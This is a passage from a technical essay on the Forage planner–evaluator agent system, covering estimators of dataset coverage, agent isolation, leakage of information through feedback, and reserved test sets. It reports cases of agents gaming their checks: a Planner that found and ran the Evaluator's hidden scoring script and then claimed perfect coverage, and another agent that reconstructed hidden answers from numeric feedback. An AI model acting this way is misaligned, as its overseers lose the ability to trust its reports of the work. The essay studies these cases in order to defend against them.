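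The problem in the table's last row particularly affects Forage, because the gap report names notices that the Planner then collects. If the Evaluator reuses its list in the next round, coverage appears to be 100%. Like the private checks, the sample has to be new each time, and the Evaluator has to calculate the overlap before it shares any results. It also can't take its sample from the shared dataset. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey of how to measure what databases lack, warns that recapture works only if the items come from the real world, not from the list already collected.

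### Items that neither search can reach

Now suppose another 100 notices exist only in scanned files that neither agent can search. The Planner still has 240 notices and the Evaluator 100, with 80 in common, so the estimate is still 300. But the true total is 400, so the Planner's recall is 60%, not 80%.

The 95% range of 276 to 323 falls well below the true total of 400 because it accounts only for chance in which notices the searches found, and the searches could not find the scans at all. Searching the same places more thoroughly would narrow the range without moving it closer to 400. The Planner's 240 notices are 60% of the total, so if all 400 had been equally easy to find, the Evaluator's sample of 100 would probably have shared about 60 with the Planner instead of 80.

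Theodoro used a working system to test the effect of dependence, replaying recorded sessions of AI agents with two logs that were each meant to record every action. The test repeatedly cut the connections that both logs relied on, doing so simultaneously, so the logs tended to miss the same actions. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and a separate ledger kept the true count. The 95% interval for an estimate from the two logs alone contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low.

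Theodoro then added a record of the system's final state, such as which files or entries had changed. This record didn't depend on those connections, and with it the interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300. The final-state record missed about 40% of the actions, more than either log had lost on average, but it helped because it missed different actions than the logs did. Likewise, an Evaluator's search can be small and incomplete, as long as it doesn't miss the same things as the Planner's.

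Nothing in the estimate shows when this condition fails. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs 20% more likely to lose the kinds of action that the final-state record couldn't show. The share of intervals that contained the true value fell from 95% to 19%, though the intervals were barely wider. Theodoro therefore concludes that someone has to check the conditions by reviewing how the system works.

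For Forage, that means checking where each agent gets its information. Method isolation stops the Evaluator from copying the Planner's methods, but both agents can still choose the same search engine or website. In the graphics-card runs with TechPowerUp blocked, the Evaluator's lessons recommended estimating the total from Wikipedia, where the Planner was also collecting. A card missing from Wikipedia could easily be missing from both agents' lists.

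The agents may also search the same places because they run on the same model, as they did in V2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. That experiment tested judging rather than searching, but two agents built on one model are unlikely to be more independent than nine separate judges.

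The ministry's contract requires a source address for every record, so the Evaluator can see which websites the Planner used without seeing its script. It can then take a different route, such as listing notices that newspapers and court rulings mention. This sample isn't perfect either, because newspapers mostly mention important notices, which the Planner is also more likely to have found. The estimate would still be somewhat low, but the sample could reveal the scans if some of its notices exist only there.

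Dividing the archive between the agents causes the opposite error. If the Planner searches only web pages and the Evaluator searches only PDF files, they will share very few notices, and the formula will give far too high a total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that counted citations by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the citations by label also turned up by name, which implied that the lists covered 27 to 35% of the total. But an author who cites something by label has little reason to cite it by name too, so the small overlap wasn't evidence that many citations were missing. The two agents should be able to reach the same notices by different routes.

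### Items found once or twice

Another group of estimators uses the number of times each item was found. Suppose the Planner collected 240 notices from 12 different searches and recorded how many searches found each one. If nearly every notice turned up several times, there are probably few left to find, but if many turned up only once, the searches have probably missed others.

The Chao1 estimator turns this into a number. Write n for the number of distinct items, f₁ for those found exactly once and f₂ for those found exactly twice. Then

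D = n + f₁² / (2f₂).

If 60 notices turned up once and 40 turned up twice, the formula adds 60² / 80 = 45 unseen notices, for a total of 285. Chao1 estimates a minimum, so the result is a total of at least 285 and coverage of at most 84%. Both bounds still hold when the 100 scans bring the real total to 400, but they do little to help find the scans.

*Knowing when to stop* (Hajič and Moss, 2025) applies Chao1 to Cantus, a database of medieval Gregorian chant, treating each manuscript as one search. The database had 25,805 distinct chants for the daily services of the Divine Office, and Hajič and Moss estimated that at least 20,661 more were missing, so the cataloguers had found at most 56%. For the chants of the Mass that change with the day, they had found at most 69%. Coverage was far lower for second alleluia verses, a small group with 38 known chants and an estimated 155 or more unknown,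 which puts coverage at no more than 20%. Cantus had catalogued only a few hundred of roughly 30,000 surviving manuscripts. Hajič and Moss caution that their model ignores where the manuscripts came from, which matters if cataloguers have favoured some regions.

The maximum size of a collection is much harder to estimate than the minimum. Efron and Thisted (1976) estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used in his surviving works. Those works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of them used only once and 4,343 only twice. They calculated that he knew at least about 35,000 more, and stated that no upper bound was possible. Chao1, applied to the same counts, gives a minimum of about 23,800 more. Both results are minimums, so they don't conflict, but neither rules out a vocabulary several times larger, because a writer could know many words that he would hardly ever use.

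Chao1 can make an incomplete collection appear complete when the sample is small. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) points out that a small sample may happen to contain no item seen exactly once. In that case, f₁ is zero and the formula adds nothing to the number of items observed.

A typical collecting script goes through a list and saves each notice once, so f₁ is 240, f₂ is zero, and the formula gives no estimate. Even if several searches find the same notice, the script may delete the duplicates before anyone counts them. The Planner should therefore record every sighting, with the search that produced it, and remove duplicates in a separate step.

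The searches also have to differ. In *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) tested estimators of this kind on people's answers. They posted more than 25,000 tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earned one cent for naming one item, such as a US state, a UN member or an ice cream flavour. The estimated number of states settled near 50 after 150 answers, although workers needed 225 on average to name all 50.

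The United Nations lists were less reliable because some workers copied the same alphabetical list from the web. In one run, copying at times accounted for more than 40% of the answers, and after 600 answers the estimate was still 40 countries too low. Most runs had less copying, and it had little effect on them. Workers who gave many answers without repeating themselves pushed the estimate too high, because they kept adding items that nobody else had named yet. In a simulation, Trushkowsky and colleagues found that this hardly mattered with more than nine or ten workers. Forage has only two agents, and each is likely to avoid repeating itself, so a dozen searches run with one script can't replace a dozen independent searchers.

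The ice cream estimate never settled because there were too many rare flavours and workers kept naming new ones. For such cases, Trushkowsky and colleagues quote the statistician I. J. Good, who thought it was usually possible to estimate "only an appropriate lower bound". They suggest predicting how many new items the next batch of work would produce.

### The chance that the next find is new

The Good-Turing estimate, which Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, supplies the starting point for that prediction. If the searches have produced s sightings in total, counting repeats, then

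chance that the next sighting is new ≈ f₁ / s.

If f₁ = 60 notices have been seen only once in s = 600 sightings, the chance that the next sighting is a new notice is about f₁ / s, or 10%. This estimate assumes that the next sighting comes from the same kind of search as the others, and *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) notes that the estimate varies a lot when s is small. If a script has saved 240 notices once each, f₁ / s is 240 / 240, or 100%, even if the script has just reached the end of the archive.

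A collection can have low coverage even when the chance of finding something new is low. About 5% of the records added to the Cantus database between 1993 and 2020 were chants it didn't already have, yet its coverage of the Divine Office was at most 56%. Cataloguers kept meeting the same common chants, while thousands of rare ones were still missing. The 5% rate also showed no sign of falling over those years, so Hajič and Moss concluded that it was too early to stop.

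After a long run of k sightings with nothing new, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the chance of a new find is below roughly 3 / k. Getting below 2% therefore takes 150 such sightings. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to decide when to stop collecting conversations between AI agents and customers. The 95% is only approximate if someone checks after every sighting and stops as soon as the result looks good, because the rule assumes that k was fixed in advance. The count also has to restart when the kind of task changes, so for the ministry, 150 repeats from the news page are not evidence that the old website has nothing new.

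Researchers have begun to apply these statistics to language models. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one question could have, including those that haven't appeared yet. But an agent may name a method without applying it. In a task from *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent was instructed to estimate how many valuable documents a group of sources held by using capture-recapture on the overlap between them. It sampled about 30 documents per source, scaled up the share that looked valuable, and called the result capture-recapture. It never used the digital fingerprints it had already downloaded, which would have shown the overlap.

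The Evaluator should therefore publish the inputs n₁, n₂ and m in the metrics file along with the estimate, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. V2 reports no such estimates. Xie's Evaluators relied on anchors and their own judgement, so nobody has yet shown how well these formulas work with a Forage pair.

### Report a range

Xie argues that "approximately 270, with 14% definitional ambiguity" is more useful than a falsely precise 285. A range is better, but the 14% can include cards the agents missed as well as differences in definition. Users need to see the two separately, because choosing a definition settles what counts, but only more searching or a better anchor can reduce uncertainty about missed cards.

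Suppose the user hasn't decided whether numbered corrections count as separate notices. The Evaluator can make the calculation both ways:

| | Corrections count | Corrections merged |
|---|---|---|
| Planner / Evaluator / shared | 240 / 100 / 80 | 210 / 85 / 70 |
| Estimated total | 300 | 255 |
| 95% range for searchable notices | 276 to 323 | 234 to 275 |
| Coverage of searchable notices | 74 to 87% | 76 to 90% |
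| Range if an index lists 100 more notices in scans | 376 to 423 | 334 to 375 |
| Coverage including scans | 57 to 64% | 56 to 63% |

A single range of 234 to 423 would include every case, but it would hide that the scans matter more than the corrections. The scans lower coverage by about 20 points, while the choice of definition changes it by three at most. Separate estimates also let the user see that the agents should find a way to read the scans before anyone debates corrections. If the Evaluator knows that scans exist but not how many, it should report the range for searchable notices and list the scans as an unknown addition.

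The ranges in the table still assume that the two searches were independent, but Theodoro describes a way to relax this assumption. Lincoln-Petersen adds 40 notices that neither agent found. If finding a notice in one search multiplies the odds of finding it in the other by 1.5, the number missed rises to 60 and the total to 320. A factor of 2 gives 80 missed and a total of 340, and reaching the true total of 400 would take a factor of 3.5. In Theodoro's own runs, allowing for factors between 1 and 1.5 gave intervals containing the true count in 271 of 277 cases, but those were logs with a good independent record. Nobody has measured the usual factor for two search agents, so the Evaluator should show a few values and state that they are assumptions. Where no anchor limits the total from above, "at least 285" is safer than any upper figure.

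### When the Planner finds more than the estimate

Sometimes a run collects more records than the estimated total. In the first graphics-card run, the Evaluator estimated 254 cards and the Planner returned 299 records, which is 118% coverage. The Evaluator treated the excess as evidence that its estimate was wrong and recorded this as a lesson for later runs, rather than capping coverage at 100% and declaring the collection complete.

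Comparing the figures for each product series showed where the Evaluator had underestimated. It had expected 15 cards in the GeForce FX series, which had 25, and 9 in the GeForce 8 series, which had 15. The run's final estimate was 285, between 254 and 299, so the Planner had probably also counted some records it shouldn't have. The Evaluator should therefore check for duplicates, invalid records and differences in how the two agents apply the definition before it raises the estimate.

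If the records are valid, their number is a new minimum for the total. Setting the denominator to that number would produce 100% coverage and repeat the lone agent's mistake of assuming that it had found everything. The Evaluator's estimates for both series were 40% too low, so its estimates for other series may be just as far off, including those where the Planner hasn't yet found enough cards to reveal the error. The Evaluator should re-estimate those series from the anchors. The measuring script should also report coverage above 100% without capping it, because a cap would hide the only sign that the denominator is too small.

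## Separate the evaluator from the planner

The estimate is only reliable if the two searches are independent, so the agents have to work without copying each other. Xie gives two reasons to keep their methods separate. If the Evaluator sees that the Planner collects from table-of-contents pages, it may look for the total only on those pages, and its estimate will leave out whatever the Planner missed. If the Planner sees the Evaluator's estimate of 110 items, it may stop at 110 even though more exist.

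Both mistakes can happen without any intention to deceive. Xie describes the two agents as partners with the same goal, and the rule mainly guards against accepting the first source or figure found. The Evaluator still reads the dataset, but it can't see how the Planner produced it.

### Four layers of separation

Xie's design separates the agents in four ways. The most obvious is that neither agent can read the other's script. The measuring script contains the exact checks, so a Planner that could read it might satisfy them without completing the collection. The collecting script lists the pages the Planner visits, and seeing that list could narrow the Evaluator's search.

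Keeping the agents' contexts separate prevents hidden information from reaching the other agent indirectly. A context is everything a language model receives as input, including its instructions, earlier reasoning and tool results. If both agents shared one conversation, hiding the scripts would achieve little because the reasoning behind them would still be visible. V2 gives each agent its own session. When a session fails, the replacement agent receives a summary of its own role's history and nothing from the other agent.

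The Evaluator also sets the standard before the Planner collects data, so that the Evaluator can't fit the standard to the result. This works fully only in the first round, because in later rounds the Evaluator can revise the contract after seeing the dataset.

Independent anchoring means requiring external anchors. Without an external anchor, even an Evaluator with its own session and hidden code could count the rows in the dataset and call that the total.

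The Evaluator sends the Planner a discovery summary, which lists the sources the Evaluator knows about. This helps the Planner, but it also steers the Planner to the places where the Evaluator searched, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimated total too low. The Evaluator can leave out sources that only mention notices, such as newspapers and court rulings, and draw its private sample from them. The Planner loses little, since these sources don't count as support for a record under the ministry contract.

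The dataset's source addresses show the Evaluator which places to avoid, but seeing them too early could narrow its search. The harness can hide the address column until the Evaluator has saved its own list of places to look.

### Who can open each file

The table lists permissions based on V2's private and shared workspaces. The rows for error messages, reserved test items and round status are additions to Xie's design.

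| File | Planner | Evaluator | Executor or harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting script, Planner's notes | Reads and writes | No access | Runs the script |
| Measuring script, Evaluator's notes and private sample | No access | Reads and writes | Runs the script |
| Dataset | Reads | Reads | Writes |
| Metrics | Reads | Reads | Writes |
| Evaluation contract | Reads | Reads and writes | Keeps old versions |
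| Gap report, discovery summary | Reads | Reads and writes | Delivers them |
| Knowledge base | Reads | Reads | Adds lessons after the run |
| Error messages | Reads its own script's | Reads its own script's | Writes |
| Reserved test items | No access | No access | Reads and writes |
| Round status (finished, out of turns, error) | Reads | Reads | Writes |

The Executor is the weak point in this arrangement because it has to open both scripts. If it runs the collecting script with its own permissions, that script can reach the measuring script and the metrics file even though the Planner can't. The Executor should give each script only the access that script needs, and should save the output itself.

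### When hiding a file wasn't enough

V1 hid the scripts by giving them names that ordinary directory listings leave out, and Xie's later check of the V1 logs found no breach. But in an early V2 experiment on a mathematics question, the Planner found the Evaluator's script, ran it, and shaped its solution to pass the checks. Two rounds later, according to the Forage project page, the agent declared perfect coverage. Xie discovered this in the logs and excluded the affected experiments from the results, but the shortcut had already entered the lessons stored for later runs.

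The metrics alone could not have revealed the breach, because a 100% achieved without it would look the same. Xie concluded that the infrastructure has to enforce isolation, since a capable enough agent will eventually find a file protected only by its name. V2 gives each agent a private directory and puts the shared files in a common area. The part of the file system that each agent can see doesn't contain the other's code.

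Settings can still fail. Xie meant V2's agents to have only their built-in tools, but a plugin from the user's own configuration loaded in every session. The agents triggered its check for available skills 324 times and never ran a skill, so it probably did no harm beyond a small extra cost. A plugin that gave both agents a shared memory would have been more serious. After a run, it is therefore worth checking which tools each session loaded and which files it opened.

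*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, a system in which coding agents improve a program over many attempts. EvoTrias uses several barriers to keep the agents from reading the scoring code. The prompt forbids them to read it, a separate service holds it where the benchmark allows, and a program checks each tool call before it runs and blocks attempts to open it. The agents know the goal, the constraints and what the score means, but after each attempt they learn only whether it was valid, its score and summary metrics.

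Ai and colleagues also tested what happens without these barriers. In one task, agents had to improve a signal-filtering algorithm. Three set-ups each ran three times with access to the scoring code and three times without. Access raised the average score on the original test signals from 0.70 to 0.80, but most of that gain came from fitting the visible test cases. On new kinds of signal, the average gain was only 0.009, and two of the three set-ups did slightly worse with access.

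In another task, packing 26 circles into a square, access changed the score by less than 1%. The scoring code tests the one arrangement that the task asks for, so an agent can only score well by doing the task well. A ministry's archive is also a single fixed target, but the Evaluator rarely has the whole list and has to score the collection against a sample. A Planner that knew the sample could collect those notices and few others. For a collection, hiding the sample is therefore more important than hiding the formula for coverage. V2 has no runs without isolation, so it can't show how much the rule contributes to Forage itself.

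### How two other projects divide access

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* describes a similar separation used to build a benchmark. One agent writes tests for a software feature and another writes a reference solution. Both receive the same frozen contract, starting code and software environment, but neither can see the other's code or results. They work in separate workspaces and sessions. By default, they also use models from different families, whereas both of V2's agents ran on the same model. Each side's critic has the same restrictions as the agent whose work it reviews.

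The benchmark also has an adjudicator, who sees a summary of both sides. When the reference solution fails a test, reviewers first work out which side made the mistake, and if the test is faulty, only the test files are changed. Forage has no adjudicator. If the measuring script wrongly rejects scanned notices, the Planner sees a low score without the reason, and the Evaluator may not notice the error. The Planner should be able to dispute a result by naming the record and the contract clause that allows it. A person could then settle the dispute without showing either agent the other's code.

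Coordination is easier in the benchmark because its contract stays fixed while the two sides work. They don't need to exchange progress reports, which Forage's agents do every round.

*LABFACTORY* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the test data from the AI agent, which builds a program for a scientific task, such as recognising certain signals in DNA. A separate computer, the host, then runs the finished program on held-back test cases and withholds the correct answers. The host gives every case a new identifier and rearranges the input fields, so the program can't rely on the original identifiers or field positions. Forage's harness could similarly shuffle the dataset's rows, because their order may reveal the order in which the Planner visited its sources.

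The agent can download public data while it builds, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary doesn't guarantee that the data excludes the test cases. One of their ten programs predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, and the records don't show whether the agent excluded the standard test set from the training data.

Forage has a different version of this problem. The Planner is supposed to find the notices in the Evaluator's private sample, since they belong in the archive. But if the Evaluator drew the sample from a public register, the Planner may find that register too and copy everything in it. It would then score close to 100% on the sample, even if it had found few of the notices missing from the register.

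### What feedback gives away

Xie describes V2's private workspaces as having "no mutual visibility". The agents can't see each other's files, but the Planner can still use the feedback to work out how many records the Evaluator expects. It knows how many records it has and can read the coverage figure, so if 240 valid records give 80% coverage, the Evaluator expects 300. Xie wanted to keep this kind of number from the Planner in case it stopped collecting once it reached that number.

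The amount of information in a report can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A report with M possible values carries at most log₂ M bits. With a denominator of 300, the number of matched items can be anything from 0 to 300, which makes 301 possible values. A bare count therefore carries at most

log₂ 301 ≈ 8.2 bits per round,

or about 66 bits over the eight rounds that V2 allows.

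A gap report that names missing items can reveal much more. If the Planner already had a catalogue of all 300 titles and the Evaluator only marked the 20 missing ones, the report could carry about 103 bits, because there are about 7.5 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 items from 300. In practice the Planner has no such catalogue, and the report also gives it titles it has never seen.

V2's gap reports became more specific over time, from noting that some series might be incomplete to naming individual cards. In one run by Claude Sonnet with Opus's lessons, the Planner had 263 cards, collected three more that the Evaluator had named, and reached 266 cards and 100% coverage. The three cards improved the collection, but the rise to 100% is not new evidence that the Evaluator's list was complete.

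An agent can also work out hidden answers from numeric feedback if it gets enough of it. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark that lets agents learn from long series of scored attempts, one agent had to predict the flow behind a cylinder. The scoring program returned a separate numeric error for every test case. The agent treated these errors as equations and reconstructed the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions.

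The benchmark's makers responded by combining or reducing the feedback, limiting submissions, and requiring waits between them. Forage's Planner has far fewer rounds, but a metrics file with a separate figure for every year, source and field would give it many numbers per round.

### Why a reused test becomes less reliable

Statisticians know this problem from holdout sets, which are data kept aside to test a model. The first test is fair because the model doesn't depend on the holdout. If researchers change the model in response to the result and test it again, they begin to fit it to chance features of that holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to limit this overfitting by counting the bits of information that the test results reveal about the holdout.

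Suppose the Evaluator has a private sample of notices. For any collection strategy chosen in advance, let β be the chance that the sample gives a badly wrong estimate of coverage. Now suppose that the Planner chooses its strategy after receiving k bits of feedback. It could have received at most 2ᵏ different messages, so there are at most 2ᵏ strategies it could have chosen. Adding up the chance of a bad estimate for each one gives

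chance of a badly wrong estimate ≤ 2ᵏ × β.

If β is one in a million, a single count with 301 possible values raises this limit to about one in 3,300. After 66 bits the limit is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The same reasoning gives a margin of error. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, set out a version that applies here. For a random sample of n notices and k bits of feedback, there is at least a 95% chance that the measured coverage is within

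√[(k ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n]

of the true coverage. The table applies this to a private sample of 300 notices from a larger archive.

| Feedback on the sample in each of eight rounds | Total bits, at most | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 points |
| "Improved" or "not improved" | 8 | 12 points |
| Coverage to the nearest 10% | 28 | 20 points |
| Exact number of matches | 66 | 29 points |
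| 20 missing titles | More than 800 | No useful guarantee |

These margins are for the worst case, in which the Planner's choices take advantage of every chance pattern in the sample. They also assume a random sample of the whole archive, so they don't account for scans the Evaluator can't reach.

Agents usually do much better than the worst case. Bertran and colleagues had Claude Opus agents develop machine-learning models for eight datasets. The agents made up to several hundred attempts and saw a validation score after each one. That score stayed close to the result on a holdout they never saw. In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. Their final models were as good or slightly better on all eight datasets.

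Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks, they made the validation set smaller or added errors to its labels. Both changes reward memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Seeing the test cases was much more harmful than seeing only a score. This is a good reason to worry more about the named items in a gap report than about the coverage figure.

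A score can still mislead when the test is very small. *EdgeBench* at first tested a simulated walking robot on a single fixed course. One agent's robot scored 301.5 on it but averaged about 12 over 100 other trials. The validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments had at least 5,000 cases. An Evaluator with a sample of 50 or 100 notices can't assume its score will hold up as well as theirs did.

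### Choose what to report

Rounding the score is the simplest precaution. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. Organisers already rounded scores and limited submissions, but had little theory about how well this worked. Blum and Hardt's method, also called the Ladder, updates a team's rounded score only when a submission beats its previous best. They proved that the scores stay accurate when teams adapt to them.

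Forage can't copy the Ladder exactly, because coverage may fall when the Evaluator finds a new source and raises the denominator, and the Planner needs that information. The Evaluator could publish coverage to the nearest 10%, update the published figure only when coverage rises, and announce any new denominator separately. It could keep the exact figure in a private file for the final audit.

The Planner also needs to know where to look. "Not improved" was enough for Bertran and colleagues' agents, which could choose among model designs they already knew, but a Planner can't learn from it that it has missed an old website. A gap report can name an area, such as "few notices from 1998 to 2003". Naming one of 30 areas reveals at most 4.9 bits. The Planner then has to search the whole area, where it may find notices that aren't in the sample, while a list of 20 titles would encourage it to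 collect those 20 and stop.

The Evaluator can also report on the sample less often. With exact counts, reporting every second round would cut the total from 66 bits to 33. The format rules are already in the contract, so the Evaluator can still list every format error, such as an invalid date, in every round without revealing which notices it is looking for.

The strongest protection is a reserved set of items that neither agent is told about. In the earlier archive of 300 notices, the Planner has 240, and the Evaluator's sample of 100 includes 80 of them. Suppose the sample is split at random into a working half and a reserve of 50 notices each, and the Planner has 40 from each. The Evaluator names the ten missing from the working half, and the Planner collects them. Coverage of the working half is now 100%, but coverage of the reserve is still 80%. The Planner now has 250 of the 300 notices,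 so the true coverage is 83%.

The reserve has only 50 items, so its 95% range is roughly 11 points either way, but it is still a far better guide than the working half.

The Evaluator should not hold the reserve, because it writes the gap report and could accidentally reveal a reserved title. It can write a script that draws the sample, and the Executor can run the script and store half of the results where neither agent can read them. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar safeguard for a metric that changes along with the agents it measures, auditing the metric against a held-out reference that it never reads.

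Keeping the titles secret isn't enough if the reserve's score affects decisions during the run. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that a summary figure still carries information when people repeatedly use it to choose a result or decide when to stop. If the Evaluator checked the reserve every round and stopped at the first good score, it would tend to stop when the score was too high by chance. The harness should therefore open the reserve only after the Evaluator has decided to stop.

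If the reserve then shows a large gap, the agents can resume work, but they need a new reserve for the next verdict. *AgentEvolver* (2026), a report on agents that revise their own systems, reaches the same conclusion about a trading strategy that lost 15.71% on held-out data while a buy-and-hold benchmark gained 47.72%. That was a valid test of the strategy, but the same data can't provide independent evidence about a version revised in response to the result.

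Dwork and colleagues offer Thresholdout as a compromise for people who can't keep collecting new test data. It compares a result on the open data with the same result on the holdout. If the two are close, it confirms only that they agree, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The guarantees depend on the size of the holdout. In a reserve of 50 notices, chance alone can move the score by ten points, so it is better to open a reserve of that size only once.

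### When a round produces nothing

Isolation also hides information that the Evaluator needs. When the Planner runs out of time, the Evaluator sees only that no new results arrived, so it can't tell whether the Planner was stuck or close to finishing.

V2's hardest mathematics question asks whether every network contains a large group of points with a certain property. In six of 18 runs on this question, the Planner used up its session on reasoning before it wrote any code, and the run produced nothing. The Evaluator sometimes stopped after a timeout because it judged the problem too hard, although the Planner may have been halfway through a derivation. On an easier question, one Sonnet run had five Planner timeouts in a row, produced its first work in round six, and then passed all of the Evaluator's checks. That result would have been lost if the Evaluator had stopped after one or two empty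 rounds.

Xie proposes a "camp manager" for a future version of Forage. The manager would monitor how quickly the Planner uses its turns, how often it times out and how much partial output it has, but would pass none of the content to the Evaluator. Xie expects these patterns to show whether the Planner ran out of resources or can't solve the problem.

Resource data can show whether a Planner has used all of its turns, but not reliably whether its method works. A Planner that repeats a hopeless method also uses all of its turns, and more time may not help one that is making progress. Resource data can still provide some evidence about the method. An unusually large download, for example, suggests that the Planner has found the scans.

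A short status message would avoid most of this. The harness could report only whether the Planner finished, ran out of turns or hit an error, which is at most 1.6 bits per round. It should take the status from its own records. EvoTrias does something similar when it schedules tasks based on events the software observes rather than on agents' reports. If the Planner ran out of turns, the harness could grant one longer round before the Evaluator draws a conclusion.

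Partial results are often more useful than resource figures. V2's harness already tries to recover usable files when a session fails. In three of Wu and colleagues' ten reported cases, the agent stopped without submitting its program, and an operator sent the saved version for testing. If the ministry's Planner had saved 60 scanned notices before its time ran out, the harness could add them to the dataset and mark the round as incomplete. If a longer round still produces nothing, the Evaluator should list the scans as uncollected and keep them in the denominator, because an empty round doesn't show that they don't exist.

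## Run the rounds and decide when to stop

Every round, empty or not, uses part of a fixed budget. V2 allows eight rounds per collection. In each round, each agent has 15 turns, where a turn is one cycle of reasoning, using tools and reading the results. The harness cuts off any call to an agent after 20 minutes. With one call per agent per round, a run can use at most 240 turns and 320 minutes of agent time.

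Xie kept the number of turns per round low so that the agents would pause often and the Evaluator could reassess the work. The mathematics tasks have 50 turns per round because an agent can't easily pause halfway through a proof. The limit is eight rounds because each agent keeps one session for the whole run, and a language model works less reliably as its session fills up.

### The steps of a round

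1. The Evaluator reads the task and any lessons from earlier runs, surveys the possible sources and makes a first estimate of the denominator. It writes the measuring script (eval.py) in its private folder and the contract (eval_contract.md) in the shared one. It also gives the Planner a discovery summary.
2. The Planner reads the contract and the discovery summary. From the second round on, it also reads the metrics and the gap report. It writes the collecting script (action.py) in its own private folder.
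3. The Executor runs action.py and saves the records in the shared dataset.
4. The Executor runs eval.py on the dataset and saves the results in the shared metrics file.
5. The next round starts with an audit. The Evaluator reads the dataset and the metrics, opens some of the records, and looks for items it hadn't counted. It may then revise its estimate, eval.py and the contract.
6. The Evaluator decides whether to continue. If so, it writes a gap report and the run returns to step 2. If not, it writes a stop report, which is an addition to Xie's design.

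V2's checklist for step 5 says the Evaluator must consider whether the denominator is still accurate, whether its checks are too lenient, and whether a surplus of records means it should raise the estimate. If eval.py changes, the harness should run the new version on the old dataset before the Planner starts again, as with a new version of the contract.

Opening the records matters most when the score looks good. In the Sonnet run with the shifted columns, reported coverage was 89%, one point below V2's target of 90%. A program that stopped automatically at 85% would have accepted the file. After opening the records, the Evaluator reassessed coverage at 33.9%. In 88.1% of rows, the name field contained a date. If each product had only one row, losing those rows would have left coverage of about 11%, so the file probably had several rows for many products.

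The run continued, and its final coverage was at least 90.7% of its own estimate. Xie credits the discovery to the Evaluator's independence from the Planner. But the error was visible in the shared dataset, so an agent without that independence could also have found it by checking the data.

### Six runs on graphics cards

The clearest record of the whole process comes from the six runs in which Claude Opus collected NVIDIA's desktop cards.

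| Run | Estimated total, rounds 1 to 4 | Final coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 254, 280, 285, 285 | 100% | $5.61 |
| 002 | 285, 285, 295, 303 | 98% | $5.72 |
| 003 | 295, 262, 274, 274 | 100% | $4.59 |
| 004 | 256, 265, 268, 269 | 100% | $5.63 |
| 005 | 255, 255, 273, 273 | 100% | $4.36 |
| 006 | 252, 260, 265, 265 | 100% | $4.38 |

Each run took four rounds and cost $5.05 on average, or about $1.26 per round. Two of the protein runs stopped after three rounds, although Xie calls four the minimum possible.

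The coverage figures aren't comparable between runs because each run has its own denominator. Run 002 has the lowest coverage, at 98%, but that is 297 of 303 cards, more than in any other run. Run 006 has 100% coverage with 265 cards.

In run 002, the Evaluator kept its first estimate of 285 for two rounds, then refined its definition of a product and raised the estimate to 295 and 303. Coverage dipped in round four, although the Planner hadn't lost any records. The same 297 cards give

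297 / 295 = 100.7%, but 297 / 303 = 98.0%.

If the estimate rises from D to D + d when the Planner has n items, the Planner needs another d × n / D items to keep coverage the same, which is about eight cards in this case. The lower coverage figure corrects an earlier one that was too high, so neither agent should try to raise it by narrowing the definition.

Xie describes the four rounds as explore, fill, fill and stop. The Evaluator in run 002 therefore raised its estimate by eight cards and stopped in the same round, six cards short by its own count.

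In run 003, the Evaluator cut its estimate from 295 to 262 because it had overcounted, then raised it to 274. A cut can make a collection look more complete without any new work. With 250 valid cards, for example, this one would have raised coverage from 85% to 95%. The Evaluator should need at least as much evidence to lower an estimate as to raise one.

Run 003's coverage also fell from 100% to 88% and then returned to 100% as the Evaluator made its measuring script stricter. If the first 100% meant 262 cards out of 262, raising the denominator to 274 would have lowered coverage only to 95.6%. The rest of the drop, about 21 cards, would have come from records that failed the new checks.

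### What evolves during a run

Xie calls this process co-evolution. The Evaluator revises the measuring script, the contract and its estimate in response to the Planner's results, and the Planner revises its collecting script in response to the metrics and gap report. Each agent also keeps its earlier reasoning for the rest of the run. Xie fixed the model versions and did not train the models, so they don't change, and only files remain when the run ends.

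The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* uses "co-evolution" more broadly, for systems in which several agents and their environment put pressure on one another to adapt. In Forage the two agents adapt to each other, but the archive does not change.

ECHO, the training method in *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), does change the models. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy and a critic together, adjusting their weights so that they repeat behaviour that scored well. The policy attempts a task, and a separate reward model scores the attempt. The critic then writes several diagnoses of what went wrong. The policy tries again with each diagnosis, and the reward model scores the new attempts. Training rewards the policy for high scores and the critic for the improvement that its advice produced.

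If the score rises from s₀ to s₁, the critic's reward is

ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)],

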